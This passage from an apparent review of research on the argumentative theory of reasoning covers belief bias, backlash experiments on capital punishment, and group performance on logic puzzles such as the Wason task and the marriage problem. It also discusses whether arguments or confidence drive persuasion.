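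Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, compare an argument of this sort with the textbook fallacy that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Both arguments treat a lack of contrary evidence as support, so they have the same structure. But people would have failed to disprove ghosts whether or not ghosts existed, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the argument should barely change the listener's opinion. In experiments the paper cites, people distinguished strong from weak versions of several such arguments much as the theory recommends.

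A strong argument in this sense can still have a false conclusion. If 400 of 1,000 drugs are safe, 360 safe drugs and 180 unsafe ones will pass the trial, so a listener who believes the argument every time will be wrong about a third of the drugs that pass. The listener has made no mistake in reasoning, because the evidence for those drugs is misleading.

Alternatively, the listener may have the probabilities wrong. Suppose the company runs many trials and publishes only the ones that find no harm. Unsafe drugs would then produce a favourable published trial almost as often as safe ones, and the true likelihood ratio would be close to 1. A listener who does not know this will still find the argument strong, and will be right to, given what they believe. Like checking a message against existing beliefs, judging arguments by Bayes' theorem is only as reliable as the beliefs the listener starts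 with.

The account also gives the speaker a larger role than Mercier and Sperber do. Hahn and colleagues argue that how much a message should change someone's mind depends on both its content and its source, and in two experiments they found that people combined the two roughly by multiplying them. This is compatible with the finding on trusted and distrusted sources if people in that study could check the arguments for themselves, as they could the liar's mathematical proof. They can't check a report of a drug trial that way, so it is worth little from a speaker they distrust.

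### Evidence that listeners are biased too

People who scrutinise an argument because they dislike its conclusion may find fault with good arguments as well as bad ones. Psychologists who study individual reasoning have long known of belief bias, the tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. For example, many people would accept that if all flowers need water, and roses need water, then roses are flowers. The argument is invalid, which becomes obvious when the same form is used to argue that if all insects need oxygen, and mice need oxygen, then mice are insects.

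In a classic 1983 study, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard found that when people agreed with an argument's conclusion, they were more likely to accept the argument and worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. The second result matters for the argumentative theory because it suggests that disagreement makes people more accurate judges as well as harsher ones. But Michael Wolfe and Christopher Kurby did not find this effect on accuracy with everyday arguments in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness* (2016). They gave people one-sentence arguments about spanking children and television violence, and measured how well each person distinguished sound arguments from unsound ones separately from how readily the person called any argument sound. In their first experiment, people were more willing to call an argument sound when they believed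 its claim, but their beliefs did not predict how well they told the arguments apart.

*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker than arguments that agreed with their beliefs. Mercier and Sperber count such extra effort in listeners' favour, but here it went largely into looking for faults. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports the same pattern in politics. Participants argued against opposing arguments, accepted supporting ones uncritically, and preferred to read their own side when they could choose. Taber and Lodge concluded that this made people's attitudes more extreme, especially among those with the strongest views and the most political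 knowledge.

In the best-known study of this kind, published in 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper selected 48 Stanford students, half of them firm supporters of capital punishment and half firm opponents. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not, along with criticisms of each study's methods. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the quality of the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher than that of the other study, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. Supporters said they had become more favourable to capital punishment, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents said they had become less favourable, by 1.7.

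Later researchers have confirmed that people rate evidence in this biased way, but not that mixed evidence drives their opinions further apart. If it did, it would be hard to see how exchanging arguments could bring people closer to the truth.

### Do opposing sides move apart?

The political scientists Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the 1979 experiment with 118 people online. Supporters and opponents again preferred whichever study suited them, by similar margins, and said they had become more extreme. But people may be poor at reporting how their opinions have changed. None of the earlier researchers who compared participants' opinions before and after reading found the two sides moving apart. The 1979 experiment also lacked a comparison group, since every student saw the same mixture of evidence.

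In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock added the missing comparisons. They randomly assigned 686 people (the corrected count from *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*) to read two studies that found deterrence, two that found the opposite, or some other combination. Among both opponents and supporters of capital punishment, those who read two favourable studies ended up about one point higher on a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence than those who read two unfavourable ones. Attitudes to capital punishment itself moved less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents.

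Guess and Coppock also ran experiments with videos about the minimum wage and with evidence about gun control. Across all three topics, 23 of their 24 estimates of how information affected people with different starting views were in the direction the information supported. The gun control study took place within weeks of a mass shooting in Orlando, when people might be expected to resist changing their minds. Most effects were small, but supporters of stricter gun laws who saw evidence against such laws became about seven percentage points less likely to support them.

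People can therefore rate unwelcome evidence as poor and still move towards it. An unbiased reasoner could do the same. Suppose that a study has a 50% chance of being sound and giving the true answer, and a 50% chance of being worthless and giving a random one, like a coin flip. It reports that the death penalty does not deter murder. Anna was 90% sure that it does, and Ben was 90% sure that it does not. Anna should now put the chance that the study is sound at only 17%, because a result she thought unlikely is more likely to have come from a worthless study. Ben should put it at 64%. But for both of them, the result is three times as probable if the death penalty does not deter murder as if it does, so Anna's confidence in deterrence should fall from 90% to 75%, and Ben's from 10% to about 4%. The lower ratings of unwelcome evidence in the 1979 study therefore do not by themselves show whether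 people evaluated the evidence well or badly.

Even if people's views moved in opposite directions, that would not prove they were irrational. *Change my view* (2026) describes formal work in which two perfectly rational people see the same evidence and disagree more afterwards, because they have different background beliefs, for instance about which sources are reliable.

Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues from a much larger set of experiments that people of opposing views respond to information in the same direction and by similar amounts. The typical effect of an article or advertisement is about five percentage points, and a third to a half of it remains after ten days. He cites work by Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood, who tested more than fifty corrections of false claims and found none that backfired. In his own example, people read a newspaper article by the Republican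 senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. In an online sample, reading it raised support by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale among Republicans and by 0.54 points among Democrats, compared with members of the same party who had not read it.

Both parties moved towards Paul's view, but Republicans, who already liked the flat tax more, moved about twice as far, so the gap between the parties widened. Moving in the same direction does not guarantee agreement. Coppock also limits his claim to facts and arguments. When people learn only that Republicans in Congress support a bill, Republicans tend to like it more and Democrats less. *Endorsements vs. Information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction for public health appeals during the COVID-19 pandemic, and reports evidence of both backlash and parallel persuasion.

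These experiments are evidence against the claim that people harden their views whenever they meet a contrary argument. Because the results are averages, some individuals may still do so. The experiments also did not test bitter disputes in which opponents insult each other, where Guess and Coppock suspect that attitudes might diverge.

Guess and Coppock's results also provide little support for a truth advantage. The studies of capital punishment that they showed people were made up, and people became more or less confident that it deters crime depending on which studies they were assigned. The participants had no way of knowing that the evidence was false, and they responded to it sensibly. People who respond this way will move toward the truth only if more or better evidence happens to exist for it.

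### Content and structure

The philosopher Maralee Harrell (2011), in *Understanding, evaluating, and producing arguments*, objects that Mercier and Sperber treat two different skills as one, though someone can be good at one and bad at the other. One is judging an argument's content, or what its premises and conclusion say, by deciding whether the premises are true. The other is judging its structure, or how the premises support the conclusion, by deciding whether the conclusion would follow if the premises were true.

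Her distinction between structure and content limits what the swap experiments can establish. The syllogisms gave participants their premises and asked what followed, so they tested almost nothing but structure. Readers of the invented studies on capital punishment mostly had to judge content, such as whether a comparison of murder rates in neighbouring states was trustworthy. The likelihood ratio combines structure and content in a single number, which helps in working out what a listener should believe but doesn't show which skill a listener lacks when they get it wrong.

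Harrell thinks that people without training are weak at judging both their own arguments and other people's. In her studies, untrained college students could pick out an argument's conclusion, but without prompting they were poor at identifying the premises and how these supported it. Mercier and Sperber's general reply is that such tests measure knowledge about arguments, not skill in using them. That is a reasonable objection to this finding, but less so to others she cites. People watching a dispute judged who had the burden of proof partly by who had spoken first, and they often mistook harmless repetition for circular reasoning. Mercier and Sperber also suggest that some poor results reflect low stakes, but Harrell points out that college courses have high stakes and that students on them still improve with specific training.

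She also cites studies in which people reasoned less well when they took part in an argument than when they watched one. This is a problem for the theory, which predicts that people reason best in the middle of a disagreement. The studies suggest that people might judge both sides' arguments better by reading them than by joining the dispute, at least if they still have reason to read critically.

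## Does the right answer spread when groups discuss logic problems?

Mercier and Sperber expect people to reason best when they argue with others who disagree with them but also want the right answer. The most direct test compares people working on a problem alone with people working on it in groups. Groups do far better on a few well-known puzzles, and these results are the main evidence for a truth advantage.

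### The Wason task in groups

In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the Wason selection task to 143 undergraduates. Thirty-two worked alone, and the rest formed 20 groups of five or six, each of which had to discuss the task and agree on which cards to turn over. Only 9% of the people who worked alone chose the right cards, but 75% of the groups did. The success rate was 80% for the ten groups whose members had first answered alone and 70% for the ten that went straight into the discussion.

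Following the best member doesn't fully explain how often the groups succeeded. If 9% of people can solve the task, 38% of five-person groups (1 − 0.91⁵) and 43% of six-person groups should include at least one person who can. So even if every such person had convinced the whole group, fewer than half of the groups would have found the answer. Some of the successful groups started without a single right member. Moshman and Geil concluded that people in these groups had worked the answer out together, and had not simply imitated someone or given in to pressure.

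For example, one member might want to turn over E and 4, while another wants to turn over all four cards. Both are wrong, but the first can explain why the K does not matter and the second can explain why the 7 does, which gives them most of the solution.

Only three of the 32 individuals (9%) solved the task, though, so the true success rate for individuals could be much higher. If it were 20%, 67% of five-person groups would include someone who could solve the task, which is not far below the 75% of groups that succeeded. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) cites two experiments with smaller gains. In one, success rose from 9% alone to 50% in groups. In the other, by a team that included Mercier, it rose from 20% to 63%.

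Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) reported the first of those experiments in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*. They also had people compete in auctions based on the Wason task instead of discussing it, and these people learned as much as those in ordinary group discussion. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute the learning in auctions partly to feedback about payoffs, which people in a discussion do not get, so the result is weaker evidence than it first appears against Mercier's view that group members need to want the same outcome.

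### When one right member is enough

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin developed a way of testing how a group turns its members' separate answers into a single one. Researchers ask each member to answer alone, then predict the group's answer using several simple rules and see which rule predicts best. Under the "majority" rule, the group gives the right answer only if most of its members had it beforehand. Under "truth supported wins", two members with the right answer are enough, since one can back up the other, and under "truth wins", one is enough.

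Suppose 20% of people can solve a problem alone, and experimenters randomly assign people to groups of five. The chance that exactly *k* members of a group are right is C(5, *k*) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁵⁻ᵏ, where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from five. The three rules then give very different predictions.

| Members right at first | Share of groups | Majority | Truth supported wins | Truth wins |
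|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| One | 41% | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Two | 20% | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Three or more | 6% | Right | Right | Right |
| **Groups that end up right** | | **6%** | **26%** | **67%** |

Laughlin found that the more easily people can demonstrate the answer to a problem, the fewer right members a group needs. Laughlin and Ellis set out what "demonstrable" means here in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks* (1986). A problem is demonstrable for a group if it meets four conditions:

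1. The members agree on a system of ideas, such as arithmetic or logic, for solving the problem.
2. The problem gives enough information for a solution within that system.
3. Members who cannot solve the problem themselves understand the system well enough to recognise the right solution when someone proposes it.
4. The member who has the right solution is able and willing to demonstrate it, and has time to do so.

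The bat and ball problem meets the first three conditions for almost any group of adults. Everyone accepts arithmetic. The total price and the difference in price together determine the price of the ball, though neither does alone. Someone who said 10 cents can easily check the right answer. Whether the problem meets the fourth condition depends on the group. A member who has the right answer but is shy, bored or short of time may never explain it.

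Many problems only partly meet the conditions. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) asked groups of four, and sets of four people working separately, to work out rules from examples. The groups were as good as the best of the four individuals at rejecting hypotheses that did not fit the evidence, but only as good as the second best at finding the correct rule. The difference makes sense because a single example can show that a hypothesis is wrong, while several different rules may fit all the examples seen so far.

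The overall success rate of groups can be a poor guide to which rule they follow. Massolo and Traversi (2025), in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, had 115 Argentine psychology students judge whether eight syllogisms were valid, first alone and then in 24 groups of four or five. Students were right 71% of the time alone, and groups 78% of the time. Truth wins matched 79% of the groups' answers, truth supported wins 77% and majority 69%, so Massolo and Traversi concluded that truth wins described the groups best. But the syllogisms were fairly easy, so most groups began with several members who had the right answer, and the three rules mostly make the same prediction for such groups. Cases in which only one member had been right are a better test of the rules, and in those cases the groups gave the right answer only 27% of the time,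 whereas truth wins predicts that they always would.

Mercier writes in his 2016 review that on problems like the bat and ball, a single member with the correct solution "nearly always convinces" the others. The Argentine result suggests this does not hold for every logic problem. Even where it does, the pattern alone can't show whether the correct member persuades the others with a better argument or by sounding more confident.

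### A crowd at a science festival

Most experiments on group reasoning use groups of about five people. Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, tested whether right answers also spread through a crowd. In 2017 they recruited 1,958 visitors to a science festival in 11 French towns and formed 33 groups of about 20 to 210 people, averaging 59. Each group worked on one of six problems.

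The participants sat in a grid, so each person had up to eight neighbours. They thought about the problem in silence for about five minutes. Then they talked to their neighbours for ten minutes, and the experimenters asked them to aim for a consensus. The participants wrote down their current answer every minute throughout.

On the marriage problem, the share of right answers rose from 12% before the discussion to 84% after it. Every group ended with at least 75% of its members right, though none had started with more than 17%. Other groups had a French version of the bat and ball problem, about a baguette and a piece of candy, and there the share rose from 41% to 91%. (Mercier and Claidière left out the 6% of responses that were neither 5 nor 10 cents.)

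If 12% of people are right and they are seated at random, someone with eight neighbours has a 64% chance of sitting next to at least one of them. To end up right, everyone else had to work out the answer during the discussion or get it from a neighbour who had only just changed their own mind. So people who had been wrong a few minutes earlier probably went on to convince others.

Mercier and Claidière also examined how discussion affects a majority vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters choose between two options, judge independently and are each more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Discussion makes voters less independent, which might make the majority less reliable when each voter is likely to be right. But if each voter has only a 12% chance of being right, the majority in a large group is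 almost certain to be wrong, and independence makes this more certain. Before the discussion, a majority had the right answer in just two of the 13 groups that worked on these two problems, both of them bat and ball groups. Afterwards a majority had it in all 13.

No group stayed silent for the whole session, so the experiment can't show exactly how many people would have found the answer with ten more minutes alone. But right answers did spread faster once people could talk than during the silent phase. In the earlier experiment by Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, with groups of 11 to 25 students, groups that could see their neighbours' answers but not discuss them improved more slowly than groups that talked.

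### Estimates and matters of opinion

Two of the festival problems asked for the number of elevators in the Empire State Building (73) and the number of goals scored in the 2010 football World Cup (145), which hardly anyone knows exactly. People can argue about such questions. Someone who knows that the tournament has 64 matches, for example, can point out that 400 goals would mean more than six per match. But nobody can demonstrate the exact answer, and the gains were smaller. The average person's error fell from 55 to 48 for the elevators and from 96 to 52 for the goals.

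A crowd's average estimate can be accurate even when most of its members are far off, because guesses that are too high cancel out guesses that are too low. Suppose the right answer is 145 goals and three people guess 45, 145 and 245. They are wrong by 67 on average, but their mean is exactly right. If they talk and move to 120, 145 and 170, their average error falls to 17, but the mean is still 145. Similarly, individuals improved on the World Cup question, but the error of the group's mean fell in two groups and rose in the other two. With the elevators, nearly everyone had guessed too low. Discussion raised their guesses, and the mean became more accurate in all six groups.

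Mercier and Claidière found that in nine of the ten groups, participants moved more towards the correct answer than towards the group's initial average. This is good evidence that they improved by exchanging information about the question and not just by moving towards the middle of the group. Still, their average error was 48 elevators for a building that has 73, so a procedure that relied on these people's considered estimates would be relying on poor ones.

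The last two problems had no correct answer. Participants had to say how much money someone should receive for losing a little finger in an accident at work, or for finding that they had eaten earthworms in a restaurant meal. Mercier and Claidière included these problems as a control because they expected discussion to have no systematic effect on the answers. They state that the results confirmed this, but warn that the questions raised too many difficulties for any strong conclusion. About a quarter of the answers did not fit their main categories, and they moved the results to the supplement on the reviewers' advice. A clear result would have helped to rule out the possibility that discussion moves people towards a shared answer whether or not it is correct.

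### Other countries and other ages

Almost all the early experiments used students in Western countries, where schools encourage people to argue in public. If the ability to judge arguments evolved, as Mercier and Sperber think, discussion should help people elsewhere too.

Boku, Yama and Mercier (2018), in *Robust Improvements on Reasoning Performance Following Discussion in Japan*, had Japanese participants solve a demonstrable problem alone, then in small groups, then alone again on a related problem, and once more after a delay. Every group in which at least one member had been right agreed on the right answer, as "truth wins" predicts. Most of the groups with no right member also found it, which Boku and colleagues say differs from results in Western countries. Participants kept their gains when they later worked alone on new problems, so they had learned how to solve this kind of problem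 and had not just gone along with the group.

*Evidence for benefits of argumentation in a Mayan indigenous population* (Castelain, Girotto and colleagues, 2016) reports two studies with indigenous Maya in Guatemala. Groups again did better than individuals. People who reasoned alone showed myside bias, and arguments for the correct answer were more likely to convince them than arguments for a wrong one. This last finding is especially useful because it concerns the truth advantage itself, not just the success of groups. In his review, Mercier also reports gains from discussion among ten-year-olds and even five-year-olds.

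People seem to underestimate how much discussion helps with logic problems. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues (2015) ran six studies in which people solved the Wason task and then estimated how well individuals and groups would do on it. The participants included Americans, Indians, Japanese, European managers and psychologists who study reasoning. Every sample underestimated the benefit of discussion, and the error persisted even after people had the correct answer explained to them or solved the task in a group. This pessimism may lead people to think a problem over alone when talking to someone would help them more.

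### What happens inside the discussions

In most of these experiments, researchers compared answers before and after a discussion but did not study the discussion itself. Aramovich and Larson (2013) point out in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups* that this left unclear to what extent members with the right answer actually demonstrate the solution to the others.

*DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) contains transcripts of 500 group discussions of the Wason task. Eighteen of the groups were volunteers from a university psychology department, and the other 482 were online workers, who earned two dollars plus a one-dollar bonus for a right answer. The groups had about three members on average. Each person answered alone, discussed the task with the others in a chat window, usually for a few minutes, and then answered again without having to agree with the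 group.

The share of fully correct answers rose from 11% to 33%. Karadzhov and colleagues also gave partial credit, a quarter of a point for each card a person handled correctly. On this measure the average rose from 0.59 to 0.72, and 64% of the groups improved. The psychology department volunteers did much better than the online workers, and their share of fully correct answers rose from 19% to 57%.

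These gains are real, but they do not fit "truth wins". When exactly one member of a group was right at the start, that person convinced at least one other member in only 35% of the discussions. In 4% of all discussions, the group talked a right member into a wrong answer. Karadzhov and colleagues call this considerably rarer, but the 4% is a share of all discussions, including those in which no one was right at the start. If 11% of people are right and groups have about three members, only about 31% of groups will include anyone who could be talked out of the right answer. Among those groups, it happened about one time in eight. The right answer still had the advantage, but a smaller one than comparing 35% with 4% suggests.

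Of the groups in which at least one person ended up right, 43.8% had started with nobody right, so much of the improvement didn't come from a right answer spreading from one member to the others. These groups spent a larger share of their messages on reasoning than the groups that had started with a right member (43.8% against 37.8%) and a smaller share on proposing solutions. This fits Moshman and Geil's view that people can build the right answer together. But some participants might have found the answer simply by thinking again for the same length of time, and the experiment had no comparison group that did this.

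Open disagreement was rare. Annotators labelled 2,048 of the 14,003 messages as agreement and 111 as disagreement. The 111 don't include disagreements that came with an explanation, because annotators labelled any message that gave a reason as reasoning. Even so, many of these chats were probably not the kind of argument in which Mercier expects people to reason best.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, analysed 100 of the groups to compare them with simulated ones. About a fifth of the people in them never posted a message. Based on everyone's last recorded choice, 11% of the groups were unanimous on the right cards and 13% on wrong ones, so slightly under half of the unanimous groups were right.

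The online results probably differ from those at the French festival for several reasons. The Wason task is harder to explain than the marriage problem, and a stranger in a chat window is easier to ignore than someone in the next seat. The festival visitors also came out of interest and were asked to reach a consensus. Laughlin and Ellis's fourth condition, that the member with the right answer is willing and able to demonstrate it, seems to have failed more often online.

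### The choice of puzzles

Mercier is an author of the festival experiment, the Japanese and Maya studies and the study of people's expectations. Their findings should still be taken seriously, because the effects are large and Moshman and Geil found a similar effect before the argumentative theory existed. But more recent work by independent teams, on DeliData and in Argentina, found weaker effects.

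The Argentine experiments are the bigger problem of the two for the theory, because syllogisms have right answers that logic can prove. In the first of two studies, Massolo and colleagues had 119 students judge eight syllogisms alone and 120 others judge them in groups of three to five. Groups judged 81% of the valid syllogisms correctly, compared with 68% for individuals. Groups did no better than individuals on invalid syllogisms (70% compared with 74%), and they did worse on invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions (50% compared with 61%).

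One of the invalid syllogisms had the premises that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses, and the conclusion that some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises. To show this, someone has to think of a case in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails, such as one where every writer is a famous woman but no writer acts. Doing so is harder than showing that 5 cents and $1.05 add up to $1.10.

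If 61% of people judge such a syllogism correctly alone, then at least 94% of groups of three or more should include someone who does, so under truth wins nearly all of the groups would have been right. Because there were only two possible answers, some of those members may have been right by luck and had no good argument to offer. But the result shows that a group can discuss a problem with a provable answer and end up less accurate than its members would have been alone. When Massolo and Traversi used syllogisms about abortion, majority rule described the groups' answers better than truth wins.

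Laughlin and Ellis's third condition, that people who are wrong can recognise the right answer when they hear it, helps to explain why the puzzles differ. People do this immediately on the marriage problem and the bat and ball, but many can't on an invalid syllogism with a believable conclusion. The condition also makes it partly true by definition that truth wins on demonstrable problems, because a problem only counts as demonstrable if the condition is met. The empirical finding is that untrained people meet it so easily on puzzles that most of them get wrong alone.

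Researchers chose those puzzles because the right answer is hard to find but easy to prove, so discussion can help most. If most people can already find the answer, discussion can add little, and if nobody can prove it is right, the person who finds it may not convince anyone. We can't tell from the experiments how many of the questions people argue about outside the laboratory have both properties.

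## Is it the argument or the arguer's confidence that persuades?

A group may adopt the right answer because the member who has it gives the best argument, or because that member sounds the most confident. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) call the second explanation the "confidence heuristic", in which knowing the answer makes a speaker sound confident and that confidence persuades listeners. Both explanations fit most of the group experiments, since people who are right tend to be more confident than people who are wrong. They differ over what happens when a confident speaker is wrong. If confidence persuades, that speaker will win the group over just as easily, and discussion will spread the truth only on questions where the people who know the answer are also the most confident.

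### When it makes sense to follow the surest person

Relying on confidence can be sensible. In *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021) had seven groups of three students decide whether a fair or a biased coin had produced a series of red and blue disks. Each student saw a different series, and the disks flashed by too quickly for anyone to calculate the answer, so the students could share little more than their judgments and how sure they were.

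Suppose one student is 76% sure that the coin is fair, and the other two are each 51% sure that it is biased. The confident student's judgment puts the odds on a fair coin at 0.76/0.24, or about 3.2 to 1. Each of the other judgments divides those odds by 0.51/0.49, or about 1.04, which leaves them just under 3 to 1. The group should therefore side with the confident student. The real groups were about as accurate as this method would have made them, although they weighted their members somewhat more equally than the method does.

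Deferring to the more confident person works only if more confident people are more often right. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, had pairs of students judge which of two irregular lines was longer, and whether statements about geography were true. When the two disagreed, they settled on the more confident member's answer 58% of the time for the lines and 65% of the time for geography. Koriat deliberately included some lines that most people misjudge. Answering separately, students got only 33% of these right but were 72% confident on average, and their joint answers were even less accurate.

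Neither member of those pairs could prove an answer from what they both already knew. On a demonstrable problem, a less confident member can offer a proof, and Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested whether that is enough to persuade a more confident partner.

### Arguments without a speaker

In their first experiment, Trouche and colleagues had 42 students in Paris solve the bat and ball problem and two similar ones. After answering each problem, the students read an argument that an earlier participant had given aloud. The printed arguments contained no phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess", so readers could not judge the arguer's confidence from tone of voice, facial expression or choice of words. In 40 cases, a student who had answered wrongly read an argument for the right answer, and 18 times (45%) the student switched to it. Nobody switched in the 35 cases where a student who had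 answered correctly read an argument for the usual wrong answer.

The researchers found the same contrast when they gave the marriage problem to people online. Of the 166 who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) changed to the right one after reading a single argument for it, and 62 of the 65 could then explain why it was right. None of the 19 who had solved the problem changed their answer after reading an argument for the wrong one. All 19 could explain their answer, so the result does not show whether people who guess correctly are as hard to mislead.

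Participants had also rated how sure they were. Of those who were wrong, 35% chose the highest of the nine ratings, "As confident as the things I'm most confident about". The more confident half of those who were wrong were no less likely to change their minds in response to the argument than the less confident half (42% against 36%, a difference small enough to be due to chance). People who thought they had a good reason for the wrong answer were more likely to change than people who thought their reason was weaker (46% against 30%). Trouche and colleagues suggest that the argument was simple enough for people to see the point at once, before they started looking for objections.

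Trouche, Shao and Mercier ran four further experiments for *Objective Evaluation of Demonstrative Arguments* (2019). People's confidence in an answer again made no difference to how they judged a proof against it, but their trust in the source of the proof sometimes did, even though they could check every step themselves. Their confidence was also in answers to puzzles they had only just seen. Claidière and colleagues acknowledge that such people may have little commitment to their answers, and someone who has defended an opinion for years may be harder to persuade.

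Readers might have responded to the argument's wording rather than its logic. To test this, Trouche and colleagues changed the marriage problem to ask whether a married person was looking at another *married* person. As before, Paul is married and Patrick is not. If Linda is married, the answer is "yes", because Paul is looking at her. If she is unmarried, the answer is "no". The right answer is therefore "cannot be determined", which is the usual wrong answer to the original problem.

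People working on each version then read the same two arguments, one for "yes" and one for "cannot be determined". On the original problem, 21 of the 50 people who had answered wrongly switched to the right answer. On the altered problem, where the argument for "yes" no longer worked, only 1 of 26 gave up "cannot be determined". The same argument for "yes" was therefore far more persuasive when it proved the answer. However, the flaw was not subtle. The argument shows that a married person is looking at an unmarried one, and readers only had to notice that the altered problem asked something else.

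Arguments for the right answer also changed minds when the researchers chose them at random, which suggests that the effect didn't depend on picking unusually good ones. With five arguments drawn from the correct ones that participants had written, 41 of 83 people (49%) changed their minds, and the rates for the individual arguments ranged from 33% to 63%. None of the 20 people who had solved the problem gave up the right answer.

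### The answer without the argument

People in these experiments read another person's argument and also learned that the person disagreed with them, and the disagreement alone may have made them look at the problem again. Claidière and colleagues tested this by telling people how 50 others had supposedly answered the marriage problem. Some read that 45 had said "yes" and five had said "cannot be determined", and others read the reverse. None of the 59 people who had answered wrongly and saw only these numbers changed their answer.

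When people also read one argument for each answer, 62% of those who had been wrong switched to the right answer if the majority supported it, and 47% did so even if the majority opposed it. Only 61 people took part in this comparison, so the 15-point gap could be due to chance, or to a modest effect of the majority that the experiment was too small to confirm.

The word of an authority had a larger effect. When the experimenters announced the correct answer without an argument, 39% of the people who had been wrong accepted it, the same share that a stranger's printed argument had persuaded in Trouche and colleagues' online experiment. When they gave both the answer and an argument, 78% accepted it.

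People who had taken the answer on trust could rarely pass it on. Only 7 of the 22 could give a complete argument for it, compared with 25 of the 40 who had also read an argument. Claidière and colleagues showed some of the faulty arguments to 35 new people who had the wrong answer, and only one ended up with the right answer and a correct reason. They also told 28 people that another participant's argument for "yes" was that the experimenters had said so. Four changed their minds, and only one of them repeated the appeal to authority.

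Claidière and colleagues conclude that authority does little to spread a counterintuitive belief beyond the people who hear the authority directly. Even if so, a teacher or broadcaster can reach many people directly. The experiments also don't show whether authority favours the truth, because the experimenters always gave the correct answer. To test that, they would have had to announce the wrong answer as well and see how many people gave up the right one.

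### A correct member against a confident one

In live discussion, speakers can show their confidence in ways that don't come through in print. Trouche and colleagues had 98 Swiss students try to solve the marriage problem alone and say how sure they were, then discuss it in 25 groups of three to five. In 11 of the 22 groups they analysed, at least one member had found the right answer alone, and all 11 groups adopted it. In five of those 11, a single member convinced others who all agreed on the wrong answer.

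One of the three excluded groups had a member with the right answer but did not adopt it. Its members argued that widowers and people in civil unions may not be clearly married or unmarried. Excluding this group is defensible because its members understood the logic and were questioning a premise. A stricter count would include it, giving 11 groups out of 12.

Most of the 11 successes fit both explanations, because the member who was right was also the most confident. The most confident member was wrong in only four groups, and the group rejected that member's answer all four times. Four cases are weak evidence on their own, but Trouche and colleagues found the same pattern among French ten-year-olds. One of the children's problems asked how long four birds take to fly around a mountain if three birds take 30 minutes. On this problem and one other, a child had the right answer without being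 the group's single most confident member in 12 cases, and the group still got it right in 11 of them.

A group member who alone has the right answer to the marriage problem could not count on confidence to win. Online, 35% of people who got the problem wrong gave their confidence the highest possible rating. At that rate, someone who is right and faces four people who are wrong has an 82% chance (1 − 0.65⁴) of facing at least one who gave the top rating. But these ratings are private, and people may not sound as sure as they feel. Ratings from before the discussion would also miss any confidence that a member with a proof gains as the others fail to find fault with it.

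If the students had deferred to a confident classmate, they would have learned an answer but not how to find it. After the discussion, they worked alone on two new problems of the same type. The answer to one was "yes" and the answer to the other was "cannot be determined", so they could not get both right by repeating the group's answer. Of the 55 students whose groups had found the right answer, only 19 had solved the original problem alone, but 31 solved both new ones.

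Claidière and colleagues divided 226 students in Lyon into 12 groups. After working alone, the students in six groups could talk to their neighbours, while those in the other six could only look at their neighbours' answers in silence. In the silent groups, the share of right answers to the marriage problem did not rise, and on the bat and ball problem it rose no faster than when the students were working alone. In the groups that talked, right answers spread quickly, even when only two students in a group of 14 or three in a group of 24 had the right answer at the start of the discussion. In one group, nobody had the right answer before or after the discussion.

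Silence also hid tone of voice and other signs of confidence, so we can't conclude from this comparison alone that arguments made the difference. Seeing other people's answers can sometimes help, too. Minson et al. (2011) found that pairs making numerical estimates became more accurate just by exchanging numbers, though they improved more by talking. Two people's estimates often err in different directions, so each can help correct the other, whereas most people who get the marriage problem wrong give the same wrong answer.

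### Passing an argument on

For a true answer to spread through a population, people who accept it must be able to convince others. Claidière and colleagues tested this with chains of online participants working on the marriage problem. People who had answered wrongly read a correct argument. The next round then read an argument written by someone that argument had convinced. Over eight rounds, the researchers found no sign that the arguments became less persuasive.

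The arguments survived this retelling because people rebuilt them from their own understanding instead of memorising them. In a separate experiment, some participants read an incomplete argument, such as a bare statement that the answer was true whatever Linda's marital status. Incomplete arguments convinced 22% of those who had been wrong, while complete ones convinced 50%. But 18 of the 26 people convinced by an incomplete argument then wrote out a complete one, supplying the missing steps themselves.

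The researchers selected a complete argument at every step of the chains, so the chains do not show how far the right answer would spread unaided. To estimate this, Claidière and colleagues simulated a population in which 10% of each generation solve the problem alone. Everyone else hears one argument from a random member of the previous generation. If it is correct, they accept it and learn to explain it with probability *t*. The share of people who have the right answer, *x*, then settles where

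*x* = 0.1 + 0.9*tx*, or *x* = 0.1/(1 − 0.9*t*).

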